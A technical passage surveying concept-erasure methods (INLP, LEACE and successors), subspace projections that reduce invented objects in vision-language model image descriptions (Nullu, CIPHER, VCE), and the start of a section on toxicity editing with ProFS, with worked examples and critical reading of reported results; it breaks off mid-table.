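In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) labelled words male-biased or female-biased by the component of their original vectors along the gender direction, then tried to recover those labels from the edited vectors.

| Test | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters (agreement with the labels) | 99.9% | 92.5% |
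| Nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words and tested on 4,000 others (accuracy) | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Correlation between a word's original bias and the bias of its neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 |

After the edit, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Since the labels came from the deleted component, these results show that the rest of the vector is enough to predict that component. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the method mostly hides bias instead of removing it. They worried that a CV-screening program trained on the edited vectors could still learn to prefer one group of words over the other.

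In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) responded with iterative null-space projection. They train a linear classifier to predict gender, project out the direction it uses, train another classifier on what remains, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than chance. The method falls outside the recipe because it trains classifiers, but it is a useful comparison. On GloVe vectors, a linear classifier could still predict gender with 80.7% accuracy after they removed ten directions taken from hand-picked word pairs, but with only 54.4% accuracy after they removed ten learned directions. Gender was evidently spread over directions that the hand-picked pairs missed.

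After 35 rounds, some tests still detected gender and others did not. Linear accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, clusters no longer matched gender, and the type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used fell to chance. But a small neural network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time, and the correlation with neighbours' bias fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

### When linear classifiers must fail

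Belrose and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean vector. For a property that is either present or absent, the difference between the two class means must be zero.

One half of the proof uses the convexity of standard training losses, meaning that they are bowl-shaped. A linear classifier outputs b + Wh, so its average output over a class is b + W times the class mean. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over the class is at least the loss at that average output. If the class means are equal, the average output is the same for every class, so always guessing that output does at least as well as the classifier.

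For the other half, suppose the means differ by a vector m. Adding a small multiple of m·h to the best constant guess's score for "present" raises that score more, on average, for inputs with the property than for inputs without it. This lowers the usual cross-entropy loss, so no constant guess is optimal.

The theorem is about convex losses, not raw accuracy. Suppose one class takes the value 1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise, and the other class takes the opposite values. Both means are zero, yet a threshold at zero is right 90% of the time. Logistic regression won't find that threshold, because its loss penalizes the rare extreme errors too heavily. So the claim that "linear probes fail" applies to probes trained in the ordinary way.

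Full projection removal turns the mean difference m into m − VVᵀm, which is zero only if m lies inside the subspace. Rank-one removal along the mean difference therefore always satisfies the condition on the data used to compute it. Removal of the top singular vector need not, as two pairs in two dimensions show:

| Pair | With the property | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.5, 2.5) | (−2.5, −2.5) | (5, 5) |
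| 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (1, −1) |

The top singular vector points along (1,1) and accounts for 50/52, or 96%, of the squared differences. Removing it moves both halves of pair 1 to (0,0) but leaves pair 2 unchanged, so the class means become (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25). A linear classifier that checks whether the first number is larger than the second still gets pair 2 right, though it has to guess on pair 1. Removing the direction of the mean difference, (3,2), instead makes both class means (0,0).

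Partial removal, with α below 1, shrinks the mean difference without eliminating it, so a new classifier can compensate with larger weights. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) reports an experiment with a filter that similarly shrinks directions without deleting them. Newly trained linear probes had a balanced accuracy of 0.893 both with and without the filter, averaged over three language models and seven target properties.

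### Making the smallest change

Many edits satisfy the condition. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that moves the vectors least, measured by average squared distance. Belrose and colleagues illustrate it with four points. The first number is 1 or −1 and has nothing to do with the property. The second number is the first plus 1 if the property is present, or minus 1 if it is absent:

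- with the property: (1,2) and (−1,0)
- without it: (1,0) and (−1,−2)

The mean difference lies along the second axis. Ordinary projection sets the second number to zero, which gives an average squared change of 2. But part of the second number comes from the first, and that part does not depend on the class. If we instead replace the second number with a copy of the first, both classes have the same points, (1,1) and (−1,−1). This hides the property just as well, with an average squared change of only 1.

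With Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations (not the singular values here) and μ for their overall mean, the two-class version of LEACE replaces h by

h − m · mᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (mᵀΣ⁻¹m)

Ordinary rank-one removal has the same form without Σ⁻¹ and μ. Both methods subtract a multiple of m, set by a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The weights must ensure that any multiple of m added to an activation is removed in full, but they are otherwise free. Using Σ⁻¹ gives the weights whose sum varies least over ordinary inputs, which makes the average edit as small as possible.

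Whitening gives a geometric version of this argument. It stretches and rotates the space so that every direction has the same variance, which puts uncorrelated quantities at right angles. A perpendicular projection in the whitened space removes what correlates with the property and keeps everything uncorrelated with it. Undoing the whitening turns this projection into an oblique (slanted) one in the original space. LEACE needs labelled examples and a covariance matrix, but no gradients.

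*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) compares two ways to erase traces such as a document's language from text embeddings. One is LEACE, and the other is removing a principal component, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did. Removing a principal component helped less consistently than LEACE and badly damaged performance on a general embedding benchmark. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes SPLINCE, a successor to LEACE that also preserves the covariance between the vectors and a task the developer cares about.

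### A failed probe and a changed behaviour

A claim that removal worked could mean that linear probes fail, that probes of any kind fail, or that the model behaves differently. LEACE guarantees only that linear probes fail, and only at the edited layer.

To defeat every probe, the edited vector must be statistically independent of the property. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) prove that an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input) would achieve this without losing other information if it met two conditions. Its compressed vector must be independent of the property, and it must reconstruct the input perfectly from that vector and the property's value. The proof assumes that the property is independent of everything worth keeping, but gender, for instance, is not independent of profession. Their method also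 needs training, and they don't claim that training meets the two conditions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports erasing gender almost completely from GloVe vectors, and gender became harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can defeat every nonlinear probe without damaging the vectors, unless we know in detail how the data was generated.

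Removing a direction can change a model's behaviour even when a retrained probe still succeeds. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a two-number example in which a model stores a value y twice, as h = (y,y). Deleting the first copy leaves (0,y), from which a new probe reads y perfectly. The model's behaviour collapses if its later layers use the first copy, but doesn't change if they use the second. Jiang observed both patterns in small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. On that task, removing the probe's direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by almost a third, yet a retrained probe was still 100% accurate.

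Gonen and Goldberg's objection applies less to language models edited at inference, because their tests matter most when someone trains a new classifier on the edited vectors. When a developer removes a subspace during inference, nobody retrains the later layers, so hiding a property from those layers may be enough. But if the removal has no effect, the result is hard to interpret, because the layers may be using another copy of the property. When Jiang used iterative null-space projection to delete everything that linear probes could find, two small pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy. Removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3%.

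Later computation can also restore what an edit removed. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes an experiment on Ouro, a language model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. Removing one concept direction during the second pass left all 42 test answers intact, while removing ten directions left only 6 intact. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports that LEACE erased every linear trace of an object's spatial extent at one layer of a transformer trained on astronomical data, but after the next attention step a probe could read it almost as well as before. The experiment doesn't show whether the model rebuilt the old representation or formed a new one.

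Making the average vectors for women and men equal across a dataset doesn't necessarily make them equal within each profession, as Ravfogel and colleagues pointed out in 2020. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from vectors that BERT, an early transformer, produced for short biographies. They then measured the gap between women and men in how often a classifier identified their professions correctly. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158.

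To erase a property throughout a language model, Belrose and colleagues work through the layers in order and compute each edit from activations that earlier edits have already changed. When they removed parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random subspaces had no measurable effect. Orthogonal projection, which satisfies the same condition on linear probes, raised the loss to 3.24, so it would have made the model appear far more dependent on parts of speech. But an orthogonal projection can never lengthen an activation, while LEACE, the oblique projection they used, can. In some models, activations grew until the output was no longer a valid number, and they had to blend in some of the orthogonal projection to keep the activations stable.

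## Removing invented objects from image descriptions

Models that describe images sometimes mention objects that are not in the image. Yang and colleagues report an example in which LLaVA-1.5, given a painting of a dog in Renaissance dress, wrote that the dog was sitting in a chair, then added a second chair, a dining table, a bowl, a clock and a person in the background. They point out that dining tables and bowls often appear with chairs. Once the model has written "chair", it is likely to write "dining table" too, whatever the picture shows.

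Researchers call this error *object hallucination*. It is one of the easier problems to study with contrastive pairs, because false descriptions are simple to produce and a program can count the errors. Most of the experiments use MSCOCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions and object labels.

### Counting the errors

The most common measure, CHAIR, picks out the object words in a generated description, matches synonyms, and checks each object against the picture's labels and captions. It has two versions:

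- CHAIR-S is the percentage of descriptions that mention at least one absent object.
- CHAIR-I is the percentage of all object mentions that refer to absent objects.

Suppose a model describes two pictures. The first description names four objects, one of which isn't in the picture, and the second names six objects, all present. CHAIR-S is then 50% and CHAIR-I is 10%. If the model cut the first description down to one object that is present, both scores would fall to zero, even though the description would also have lost two correct objects. Huang therefore recommends reporting caption length and the amount of correct content next to CHAIR. CHAIR also doesn't count most other mistakes, such as getting a car's colour wrong or putting a cup on the wrong side of a plate.

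Researchers usually report BLEU as well, to check that an edit has not damaged the writing. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a description shares with human-written reference captions. It measures accuracy poorly, because one false noun changes only a few sequences and an accurate description in unusual words scores badly.

A third measure, POPE, uses direct questions about whether an object is in the picture. Yang and colleagues used 500 pictures with six questions each, half of them about objects that were present. The absent objects were chosen at random, from a list of common objects, or "adversarially" from objects that tend to appear with those in the picture. Recall is the percentage of present objects for which the model answers "yes", and precision is the percentage of its "yes" answers that are right.

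POPE can expose a tendency to say yes to everything. In the random version, unedited MiniGPT-4 confirmed 97% of the present objects, but its precision of 58.7% implies that it also confirmed 68% of the absent ones. After Yang and colleagues edited the model with Nullu, it confirmed 24% of the absent objects, and its accuracy rose from 64.3% to 77.2%. In the adversarial version, the rate of false confirmations fell from 87% to 45%. But the edit also made the model deny more real objects, with the share rising from 3% to 21% in the random version. Despite the higher accuracy, the edit would not be an improvement for a task where missing a real object is much worse than inventing one.

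The offline variant of POPE (OPOPE) asks no questions. The model describes the picture, and a program searches the description for the same six objects. Recall now means the percentage of sampled present objects that the description mentions, which is the information CHAIR lacks. The usual summary score hides it, however. OPOPE combines precision p and recall q as

F = (1 + β²)pq / (β²p + q), with β = 0.2

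which gives precision far more weight. Unedited LLaVA-1.5 had a precision of 98.4% and a recall of 64.1% in the random version, for an F of 96.4. If its recall had dropped to 50% with no change in precision, F would still have been 94.9.

### Making pairs by editing the picture

Dastmalchi and colleagues published a removal method called CIPHER in March 2026. Its calibration starts from 5,000 pictures and captions in MSCOCO's training set:

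1. GPT-3.5 rewrites each caption to include plausible objects that are not in the picture.
2. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, alters the picture to suit the false caption, five times with different random noise.
3. The model under repair processes the original, true caption six times, once with the original picture and once with each altered one.
4. At each layer, the average over the caption tokens and the five altered pictures, minus the average for the original picture, gives one row of a 5,000-row difference matrix for the SVD.

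The second step relies on how image generators work. Stable Diffusion holds a picture as a compressed vector z₀. Adding random noise ε gives

z = √ᾱ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

where ᾱ shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The generator then removes the noise gradually, guided by the false caption, so that a bunch of grapes might appear on a table that had none.

The amount of noise controls how well the two pictures in a pair match. Very little noise hardly changes the picture, while a lot makes the generator rebuild the scene from the caption, so that the two pictures differ in almost everything. Dastmalchi and colleagues compared noise levels at a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the generator's schedule. Half the schedule gave the lowest CHAIR-S, which they attribute to the pictures keeping their structure while their content changes.

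CIPHER applies full projection removal in layers 16–32 at each generation step. For LLaVA-1.5, with rank 8 and activations of 4,096 numbers, this adds about 65,000 multiplications per token in each layer. The total over 17 layers is 1.1 million, compared with roughly 7 billion for the model itself.

### Results on three models

Dastmalchi and colleagues tested CIPHER on random samples of 500 MSCOCO validation pictures, with descriptions of at most 64 tokens. They compared it with figures that Yang and colleagues had published for the unedited models:

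| Measure | Version | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR-S | Unedited, greedy | 20.40 | 32.40 | 22.90 |
| | Unedited, beam search | 19.50 | 30.10 | 20.30 |
| | CIPHER | 13.05 | 18.48 | 13.60 |
| CHAIR-I | Unedited, greedy | 7.08 | 12.20 | 8.62 |
| | Unedited, beam search | 6.84 | 11.87 | 7.62 |
| | CIPHER | 4.53 | 8.33 | 4.92 |
| BLEU | Unedited, greedy | 15.72 | 14.57 | 15.01 |
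| | Unedited, beam search | 15.99 | 15.35 | 15.43 |
| | CIPHER | 15.82 | 15.10 | 16.25 |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, while beam search keeps several candidate continuations and compares them. The paper emphasises CIPHER's gains over greedy decoding, such as the fall in CHAIR-S from 20.40 to 13.05 on LLaVA-1.5. But CIPHER ran with a beam of three, and beam search alone reduces invented objects somewhat. Compared with the unedited models using beam search, CIPHER still lowers CHAIR-S by a large amount: 33% on LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2, and 39% on MiniGPT-4. It improves BLEU over greedy decoding but scores slightly below beam search on two of the three models.

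The OPOPE results are the best evidence that CIPHER does more than make descriptions vaguer. For descriptions of up to 256 tokens, the percentage of sampled present objects that the model mentioned rose from 64.07% to 64.58% on LLaVA-1.5, from 45.53% to 46.00% on MiniGPT-4, and from 60.30% to 60.57% on mPLUG-Owl2. Precision also rose, by 1.7 to 4.1 points, so the edited models mentioned fewer absent objects without dropping real ones. OPOPE covers longer descriptions than the CHAIR test, but it does not measure whether they lose colours, actions or other details.

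Dastmalchi and colleagues also had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, grade descriptions of the 24 varied pictures in LLaVA-Bench. CIPHER raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy score from 6.79 to 7.08 out of 10 and its detail score from 6.33 to 6.75. Both scores also rose on the other two models. Yang and colleagues ran a similar evaluation on the same benchmark, in which unedited LLaVA-1.5 scored 5.89 for accuracy and 5.02 for detail. The same model's accuracy score therefore differs by 0.9 between the two papers, about three times the improvement from CIPHER. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable because GPT-4V graded both descriptions together, but 24 pictures are too few for strong conclusions.

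CIPHER processed 0.70 pictures a second, the same as unedited greedy decoding and faster than unedited beam search, at 0.55. The speed figure probably comes from greedy decoding and the CHAIR scores from beam search, because an edit that adds work should not make a model with a beam of three run faster. Either way, projection is much faster than most alternatives. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which also runs the model on a distorted picture and compares the two sets of predictions, processed 0.35 pictures a second. HALC, the strongest rival on CHAIR-S that does not remove a subspace, scored 16.90 on LLaVA-1.5 but processed only 0.05 pictures a second.

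A further experiment tested CIPHER on pictures with increasing amounts of noise. Invented objects became more common with and without the edit, but CHAIR-S was lower with CIPHER at every noise level, and the difference grew when the noise was severe. This fits the idea that the removed directions represent guesses the model relies on when the image is unclear.

### Choosing layers and rank

The layer comparison on LLaVA-1.5, listed here from the lowest CHAIR-S to the highest, is less tidy than the authors' explanation of it:

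| Layers edited | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|
| 16–32 | 13.05 | 4.53 |
| 8–16 | 13.52 | 4.82 |
| 24–32 | 14.00 | 4.64 |
| 20–32 | 14.10 | 4.84 |
| 8–24 | 14.10 | 5.02 |
| 28–32 | 14.48 | 5.10 |
| 16–24 | 18.10 | 5.86 |

Layers 16–32 give the best result, but layers 8–16 do almost as well. The gap of 0.47 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.57 across runs of the main result. The only range that does poorly is layers 16–24, which is part of the best range. Dastmalchi and colleagues argue that the upper layers work best because they carry richer meaning, but a simple account in which invented objects are represented in the upper layers does not predict these results.

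To choose the rank, they tried 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 directions on LLaVA-1.5. Rank 8 gave the lowest scores on both versions of CHAIR and the highest BLEU. Similar sweeps led them to choose rank 64 for MiniGPT-4 and rank 32 for mPLUG-Owl2. Yang and colleagues had chosen rank 4 for LLaVA-1.5, 8 for MiniGPT-4 and 32 for mPLUG-Owl2, so the two groups' choices matched only on mPLUG-Owl2.

The best CHAIR-S in the layer comparison, 13.05, is also the main reported result, and both come from MSCOCO's validation images. If the images used to choose the settings overlap with those used for the reported result, 13.05 will somewhat overstate how well the method works.

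### Text-made, image-made and noise-made pairs

Nullu and CIPHER start from similar false captions. Nullu keeps the picture the same and changes the caption, so the difference between activations partly reflects which words were swapped. CIPHER keeps the caption the same and changes the picture with an image generator, so any difference at the caption tokens must come from the picture, through attention. However, the generator also changes textures and small details unrelated to the false object, and these changes contaminate the difference.

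Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCE*, offer a cheaper design that needs neither captions nor labels. They run the model on a picture and on a noisy copy of it, with the same prompt. With the picture obscured, the model has to rely more on the associations it learned from text. The method then compares the score (logit) that each token receives under the two pictures and gives more weight to tokens whose scores change unusually much. It divides each change by a robust estimate of the typical spread, which gives a value z:

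- for z below 1.5, the token gets a weight of 0.05
- for z above 3.5, it gets a weight of 1
- in between, the weight rises along a curve, reaching about 0.29 at z = 2.5.

The weighted average of the activation differences becomes one row of the difference matrix, and the SVD proceeds as usual.

Both Nullu and VCE write the projection into the weights of the selected layers, which for a single matrix has the same effect as projecting its output live. Neither slows the model down. Huang and colleagues measured 7.2 seconds per answer for LLaVA-1.5 before and after their edit, compared with 14.1 seconds for VCD. The table compares the CHAIR-S results of the three methods with each paper's own greedy baseline:

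| Method | What differs within a pair | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nullu | Caption | 20.40 → 15.20 | 32.40 → 21.40 | 22.90 → 15.60 |
| VCE | Noise in the picture | 19.3 → 15.4 | 30.4 → 21.7 | 20.1 → 15.3 |
| CIPHER | Objects in the picture | 20.40 → 13.05 | 32.40 → 18.48 | 22.90 → 13.60 |

CIPHER has the lowest scores, but the methods also differ in rank and in where they apply the projection. Dastmalchi and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the pairs by building the basis for LLaVA-1.5 in three ways. Altered captions gave a CHAIR-S of 15.20, altered pictures 13.05, and both together 15.71. The altered-caption scores match Nullu's published scores exactly on CHAIR-S, CHAIR-I (5.30) and BLEU (15.69). If Dastmalchi and colleagues reused those scores, they changed the rank from 4 to 8 and moved the projection from the weights to the live activations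 at the same time as they changed the pairs.

In a second experiment, Dastmalchi and colleagues trained linear probes on 400 examples to tell clean activations from altered ones, and tested them on another 1,000. Accuracy was 73% to 80% with altered captions, depending on the layer, and 86% to 89% with altered pictures. They conclude that altered pictures give a clearer hallucination signal, but a probe could also succeed by detecting traces of the image generator. One way to check would be to run pictures through the same noising and denoising with their true captions, and see whether a probe can still tell them from the originals.

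VCE complicates the claim that pairs made from images are better, because its pairs also differ only in the picture, yet its results are close to Nullu's. The results may depend more on how the picture is changed than on using changed pictures at all. VCE's noise removes evidence for every object at once, while CIPHER's edits add particular false objects to an otherwise intact scene. Huang's review makes the related point that when degrading an image removes an object word from the description, this shows that the model was sensitive to the picture, but not that it had identified the object correctly.

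The Nullu and VCE papers both found rank 4 best, but their tests should not count as two independent confirmations until someone repeats them. Both papers tried ranks 2, 4, 8 and 16 on LLaVA-1.5, and the same four ranges of layers. VCE's CHAIR-S for the four ranks was 20.0, 15.4, 17.6 and 17.4, each 0.2 points away from Nullu's. Across the layer ranges, the two never differ by more than 0.3 points. One would expect larger differences, because the papers used different pairs and baselines, and Yang and colleagues' own result varied by 0.6 points between runs.

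VCE's results labeled POPE appear to come from the offline variant. For the unedited LLaVA-1.5, VCE reports an accuracy of 79.18, a precision of 92.67 and an "F1" of 91.13. On a balanced set of questions, that accuracy and precision would imply a recall of about 63% and an ordinary F1 of about 75, whereas the formula with β = 0.2 gives about 91.

### What the removed directions contain

Yang and colleagues matched Nullu's directions for LLaVA-1.5 to the vocabulary words they most resemble. Most of these words are used to place one more thing in a scene, such as "background", "nearby", "left", "right", "another", "closer" and "position". Few name objects. Many of the matched words were also frequent in the model's descriptions of distorted pictures and became less frequent after the edit. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the subspace encodes tendencies of the language model that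 do not depend on the picture.

This would explain why four directions can reduce errors involving many different objects. The edit would weaken the tendency to add things to the background, where many invented objects appear, without needing a direction for each object. It would also be expected to remove some true objects, since real things can be nearby or in the background too. Nullu's OPOPE results show little such loss, with recall falling only from 64.07% to 63.63% on LLaVA-1.5 and rising slightly on MiniGPT-4. MiniGPT-4's recall fell much more on POPE, where the model answers direct questions about objects it might never have mentioned on its own.

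Another test by Yang and colleagues is weaker than it looks. They took 100 pictures for which the edit had removed an error, and computed the difference between the unedited and edited activations. These differences had components in the subspace about ten times as large as those of random vectors. But the edit works by removing that subspace, so the differences would have larger components there than random vectors even if the subspace had nothing to do with invented objects.

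The Nullu paper also compares its method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In a simplified model with one linear layer, the first DPO step changes the weights by a sum of two terms. One depends on the difference between the paired activations, which Nullu's SVD summarises. The other depends on the difference between the vectors for the output words, and Nullu has no counterpart to it. The two methods therefore use some of the same information, but this doesn't show that one can replace the other.

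The CHAIR tables in these papers compare the methods with other ways of reducing invented objects, but not with removing random subspaces of the same size. CHAIR drops sharply while recall stays steady, which makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, but a random control matched for the amount removed would test this more directly.

### A different mixture for each picture

Nullu, VCE and CIPHER apply the same projection to every picture. Cheraghian, Dastmalchi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Global Editing*, argue that errors come in several kinds and that a single subspace will correct some pictures too little and others too much. Their method, from August 2026, adjusts the edit to the picture. It still uses fixed bases and no training, but calibration now produces several of them:

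1. GPT-4 alters true captions by adding absent objects, changing attributes such as colour or number, or changing how objects relate to one another.
2. For each picture, the software computes the difference in activations between the false and the true caption, averaged over tokens and then over the selected layers.
3. K-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number K of groups around their averages, divides the differences into clusters.
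4. A separate SVD of each cluster gives a basis Vₖ with r directions.

The clusters are supposed to correspond to kinds of error, or "modes". The best number of clusters was 7 for LLaVA-1.5, 11 for MiniGPT-4 and 5 for mPLUG-Owl2. Cheraghian and colleagues chose these numbers on MSCOCO's training pictures before testing on others, which is safer than tuning on the test data.

When a new picture arrives, the model processes it together with the prompt, then processes a copy in which 70% of the salient regions are blank. The difference between the two sets of activations, δ, shows how this model's state changes when it loses most of the visual evidence. At each layer, the length of the part of δ inside each basis, ‖Vₖᵀδ‖, is the score for that mode. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. The software sums those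 numbers over layers to get γₖ for each mode, then applies a second softmax to γₖ/τ, where the temperature τ controls how strongly the largest value dominates. This gives the final weights βₖ, and the edit is

h − Ph, with P = β₁V₁V₁ᵀ + β₂V₂V₂ᵀ + … + βₖVₖVₖᵀ

where the sum runs over all K modes. The masked picture costs one extra pass per request, not one per token. Masking worked better for choosing the weights than adding noise or blurring the picture did.

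The blended matrix P behaves differently from a projection. Take two modes, each with a single direction, at right angles to each other, and let their weights be 0.7 and 0.3. (With two modes, these weights arise when γ₁ exceeds γ₂ by 0.85τ.) If an activation has components of 10 and 10 along the two directions and 5 along a third, then

- P takes away 0.7 × 10 = 7 from the first component and 0.3 × 10 = 3 from the second
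- the activation goes from (10, 10, 5) to (3, 7, 5).

The edit removes 70% of one component and 30% of the other, so some of each remains. A projection would change nothing if applied a second time, but applying this edit again gives (0.9, 4.9, 5). Cheraghian and colleagues correctly say that P is not a projection in general, but they list mutually orthogonal subspaces as an exception. The example shows that orthogonal subspaces are not enough, because one mode would also need to have all the weight.

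If all the modes shared a direction, P would remove it completely, because P's weights add up to one. The method therefore acts most strongly on what the modes have in common, and more weakly on what distinguishes them. Each VₖVₖᵀ removes r directions in full, so their weighted average always removes the equivalent of r directions, however many modes there are. For LLaVA-1.5, with r = 4, the method spreads the equivalent of a rank-4 projection over as many as 28 directions. The masked picture affects only how the method spreads this removal, so a picture that the model would have described perfectly gets the same total edit as one that it would have got badly wrong.

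Calibration averages the differences over layers, so every edited layer uses the same bases. The weights for a given image are also the same at every layer. Partial removal therefore compounds across layers more reliably than it would if each layer had its own basis. Over 17 layers, a weight of 0.3 would leave only about 0.2% of a component if nothing restored it between edits.

The number of directions per mode shows how easily CHAIR can mislead. On LLaVA-1.5, Cheraghian and colleagues found:

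| Directions per mode | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 6.1 | 15.6 |
| 2 | 15.2 | 5.3 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14.6 | 4.9 | 15.6 |
| 8 | 14.5 | 4.8 | 14.2 |
| 16 | 13.2 | 4.2 | 13.4 |
| 32 | 12.5 | 4.0 | 12.9 |
| 64 | 11.3 | 3.9 | 12.7 |

Removing 64 directions gives the best CHAIR score, better than CIPHER's, but BLEU holds steady only up to 4 directions and then falls by almost a fifth. Cheraghian and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that the edit removes meaningful content along with the errors, and they chose 4. The drop does show that the text changed in ways that CHAIR does not penalise, but it doesn't show whether the descriptions became shorter, vaguer or just less like the reference captions. Recall from the offline test at each setting would have helped to answer that.

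With the chosen settings, the method scored a CHAIR-S of 14.60 on LLaVA-1.5, 21.01 on MiniGPT-4 and 15.21 on mPLUG-Owl2. These scores are better than Nullu's by 0.60, 0.39 and 0.39 points, but the two methods' standard deviations range from 0.35 to 1.20. They are worse than CIPHER's by 1.55, 2.53 and 1.61 points. The method's paper and the CIPHER paper share three authors and list the same baseline figures. The method's paper, the later of the two, cites CIPHER but does not include it in the tables.

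There is still little evidence that adapting the edit to each picture helps. Nullu is the closest comparison because this method makes its pairs from captions, and the gain over Nullu in CHAIR-S is within the noise. The gap between this method and CIPHER suggests that better pairs help more than a more elaborate way of applying them. The two ideas are compatible, and Dastmalchi and colleagues propose a projection that changes with the input as future work. Clustering CIPHER's differences and weighting the clusters for each picture would show whether adaptation adds anything once the pairs are good.

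### Newer models and other kinds of picture

The CHAIR results for all four methods come from the same three models, which date from 2023. A newer model that invents fewer objects would have less to gain, but the edit would still alter every activation it was applied to. The model's remaining errors might also come from misreading small or blurred details rather than from habits of language, in which case removing words like "nearby" and "background" would fix few of them. The best rank varied from 8 to 64 across three models of the same generation, so a developer would have to repeat the calibration for each new model.

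The calibration pictures and most of the test pictures also come from MSCOCO, so the edit was tested on the same kinds of scene, and largely the same objects, that it was derived from. Huang and colleagues mention medical scans and self-driving cars as places where invented objects could do harm, but results on everyday photographs are weak evidence of how a basis would transfer to either. Dastmalchi and colleagues report improvements for LLaVA-1.5, as judged by GPT-4, in all eight categories of MMHal, a benchmark that also covers attributes, counting and spatial relations. The gains were smaller for relations and comparisons than for attributes and overall descriptions.

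The effect of description length is also an open question. Yang and colleagues found that longer descriptions contain more invented objects, and that Nullu kept its advantage as the token limit rose. But the main CHAIR scores come from descriptions that stop at 64 tokens, often before the model has finished describing the background.

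## Reducing toxic text and harmful answers

Researchers study two related problems, toxic text and harmful answers. Toxic text contains insults, slurs or threats, while a harmful answer, such as instructions for making a bomb, can be polite. There is no checklist for harm as there is for the objects in a picture, so researchers have a classifier or another language model judge the text.

The usual test for toxicity is the challenge subset of RealToxicityPrompts, about 1,200 sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic continuations. The model continues each opening, and the Detoxify classifier scores the result. The toxicity figures below are average scores on a scale from 0% to 100%. Researchers measure perplexity on Wikipedia text to check whether an edit has made the model worse at ordinary language. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns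 to each token. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

### A common part, a toxic part and a context part

Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, introduced ProFS, a weight edit for reducing toxicity. It builds a projection into the feed-forward weights of the upper layers, so nothing extra runs when the model answers. Its account of what an activation contains also helps to explain the live methods. For a toxic text and its clean partner, the account is

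- h⁺ ≈ a⁺μ + Bf + c + noise
- h⁻ ≈ a⁻μ + c + noise

Here μ is a direction common to all text, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the amounts of it in the two activations. The columns of B are the toxic directions, f gives the amount of each, and c is the context the two texts share. Subtracting one activation from the other gives (a⁺ − a⁻)μ + Bf + noise. The context cancels, but some of the common part remains because the two texts rarely have exactly the same amount of it. The common part is so large that even a small mismatch can be much larger than the toxic part.

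Suppose activations have three numbers, for the common, toxic and context parts in that order:

| Pair | Toxic text | Clean text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (22, 3, 5) | (20, 0, 5) | (2, 3, 0) |
| 2 | (18, 3, −4) | (22, 0, −4) | (−4, 3, 0) |
| 3 | (25, 3, 2) | (19, 0, 2) | (6, 3, 0) |
| 4 | (17, 3, −3) | (21, 0, −3) | (−4, 3, 0) |

The squared differences add up to 72 along the common axis and 36 along the toxic axis, so the first singular vector is the common direction. Removing it would turn (20, 0, 5) into (0, 0, 5), which erases most of a clean activation without reducing toxicity.

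ProFS avoids this by estimating μ as the average clean activation, here (20.5, 0, 0), and removing the component along μ from every difference before the SVD. All four differences become (0, 3, 0), so the first singular vector is now the toxic direction. Uppaal and colleagues call this step centring, but it does not subtract the average row. Subtracting that row would remove the toxic direction here. Their version loses less, but the edit does not remove any part of the toxic subspace that lies along μ.

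On GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, toxicity fell from 48.00% to 26.83% with the step and to 9.91% without it. But without the step, perplexity rose to 94.89, compared with 29.70 for the unedited model and 32.50 after the full method, and the model produced fragments of code and invented words. A toxicity classifier rates nonsense as non-toxic, so toxicity figures mean little without a measure of fluency.

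Uppaal and colleagues also matched GPT-2's singular vectors to the vocabulary words they most resemble. The first two gave swear words. The third gave words such as "disclaimer" and "Statement", and the fourth gave "nation" and "globalization". They removed two directions from GPT-2 and ten from each of the larger models. They used 500 pairs, and compared the results with DPO, the training method based on preferred and rejected answers, which had 2,000:

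| Model | Toxicity, unedited | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, ProFS | Perplexity, unedited | Perplexity, ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
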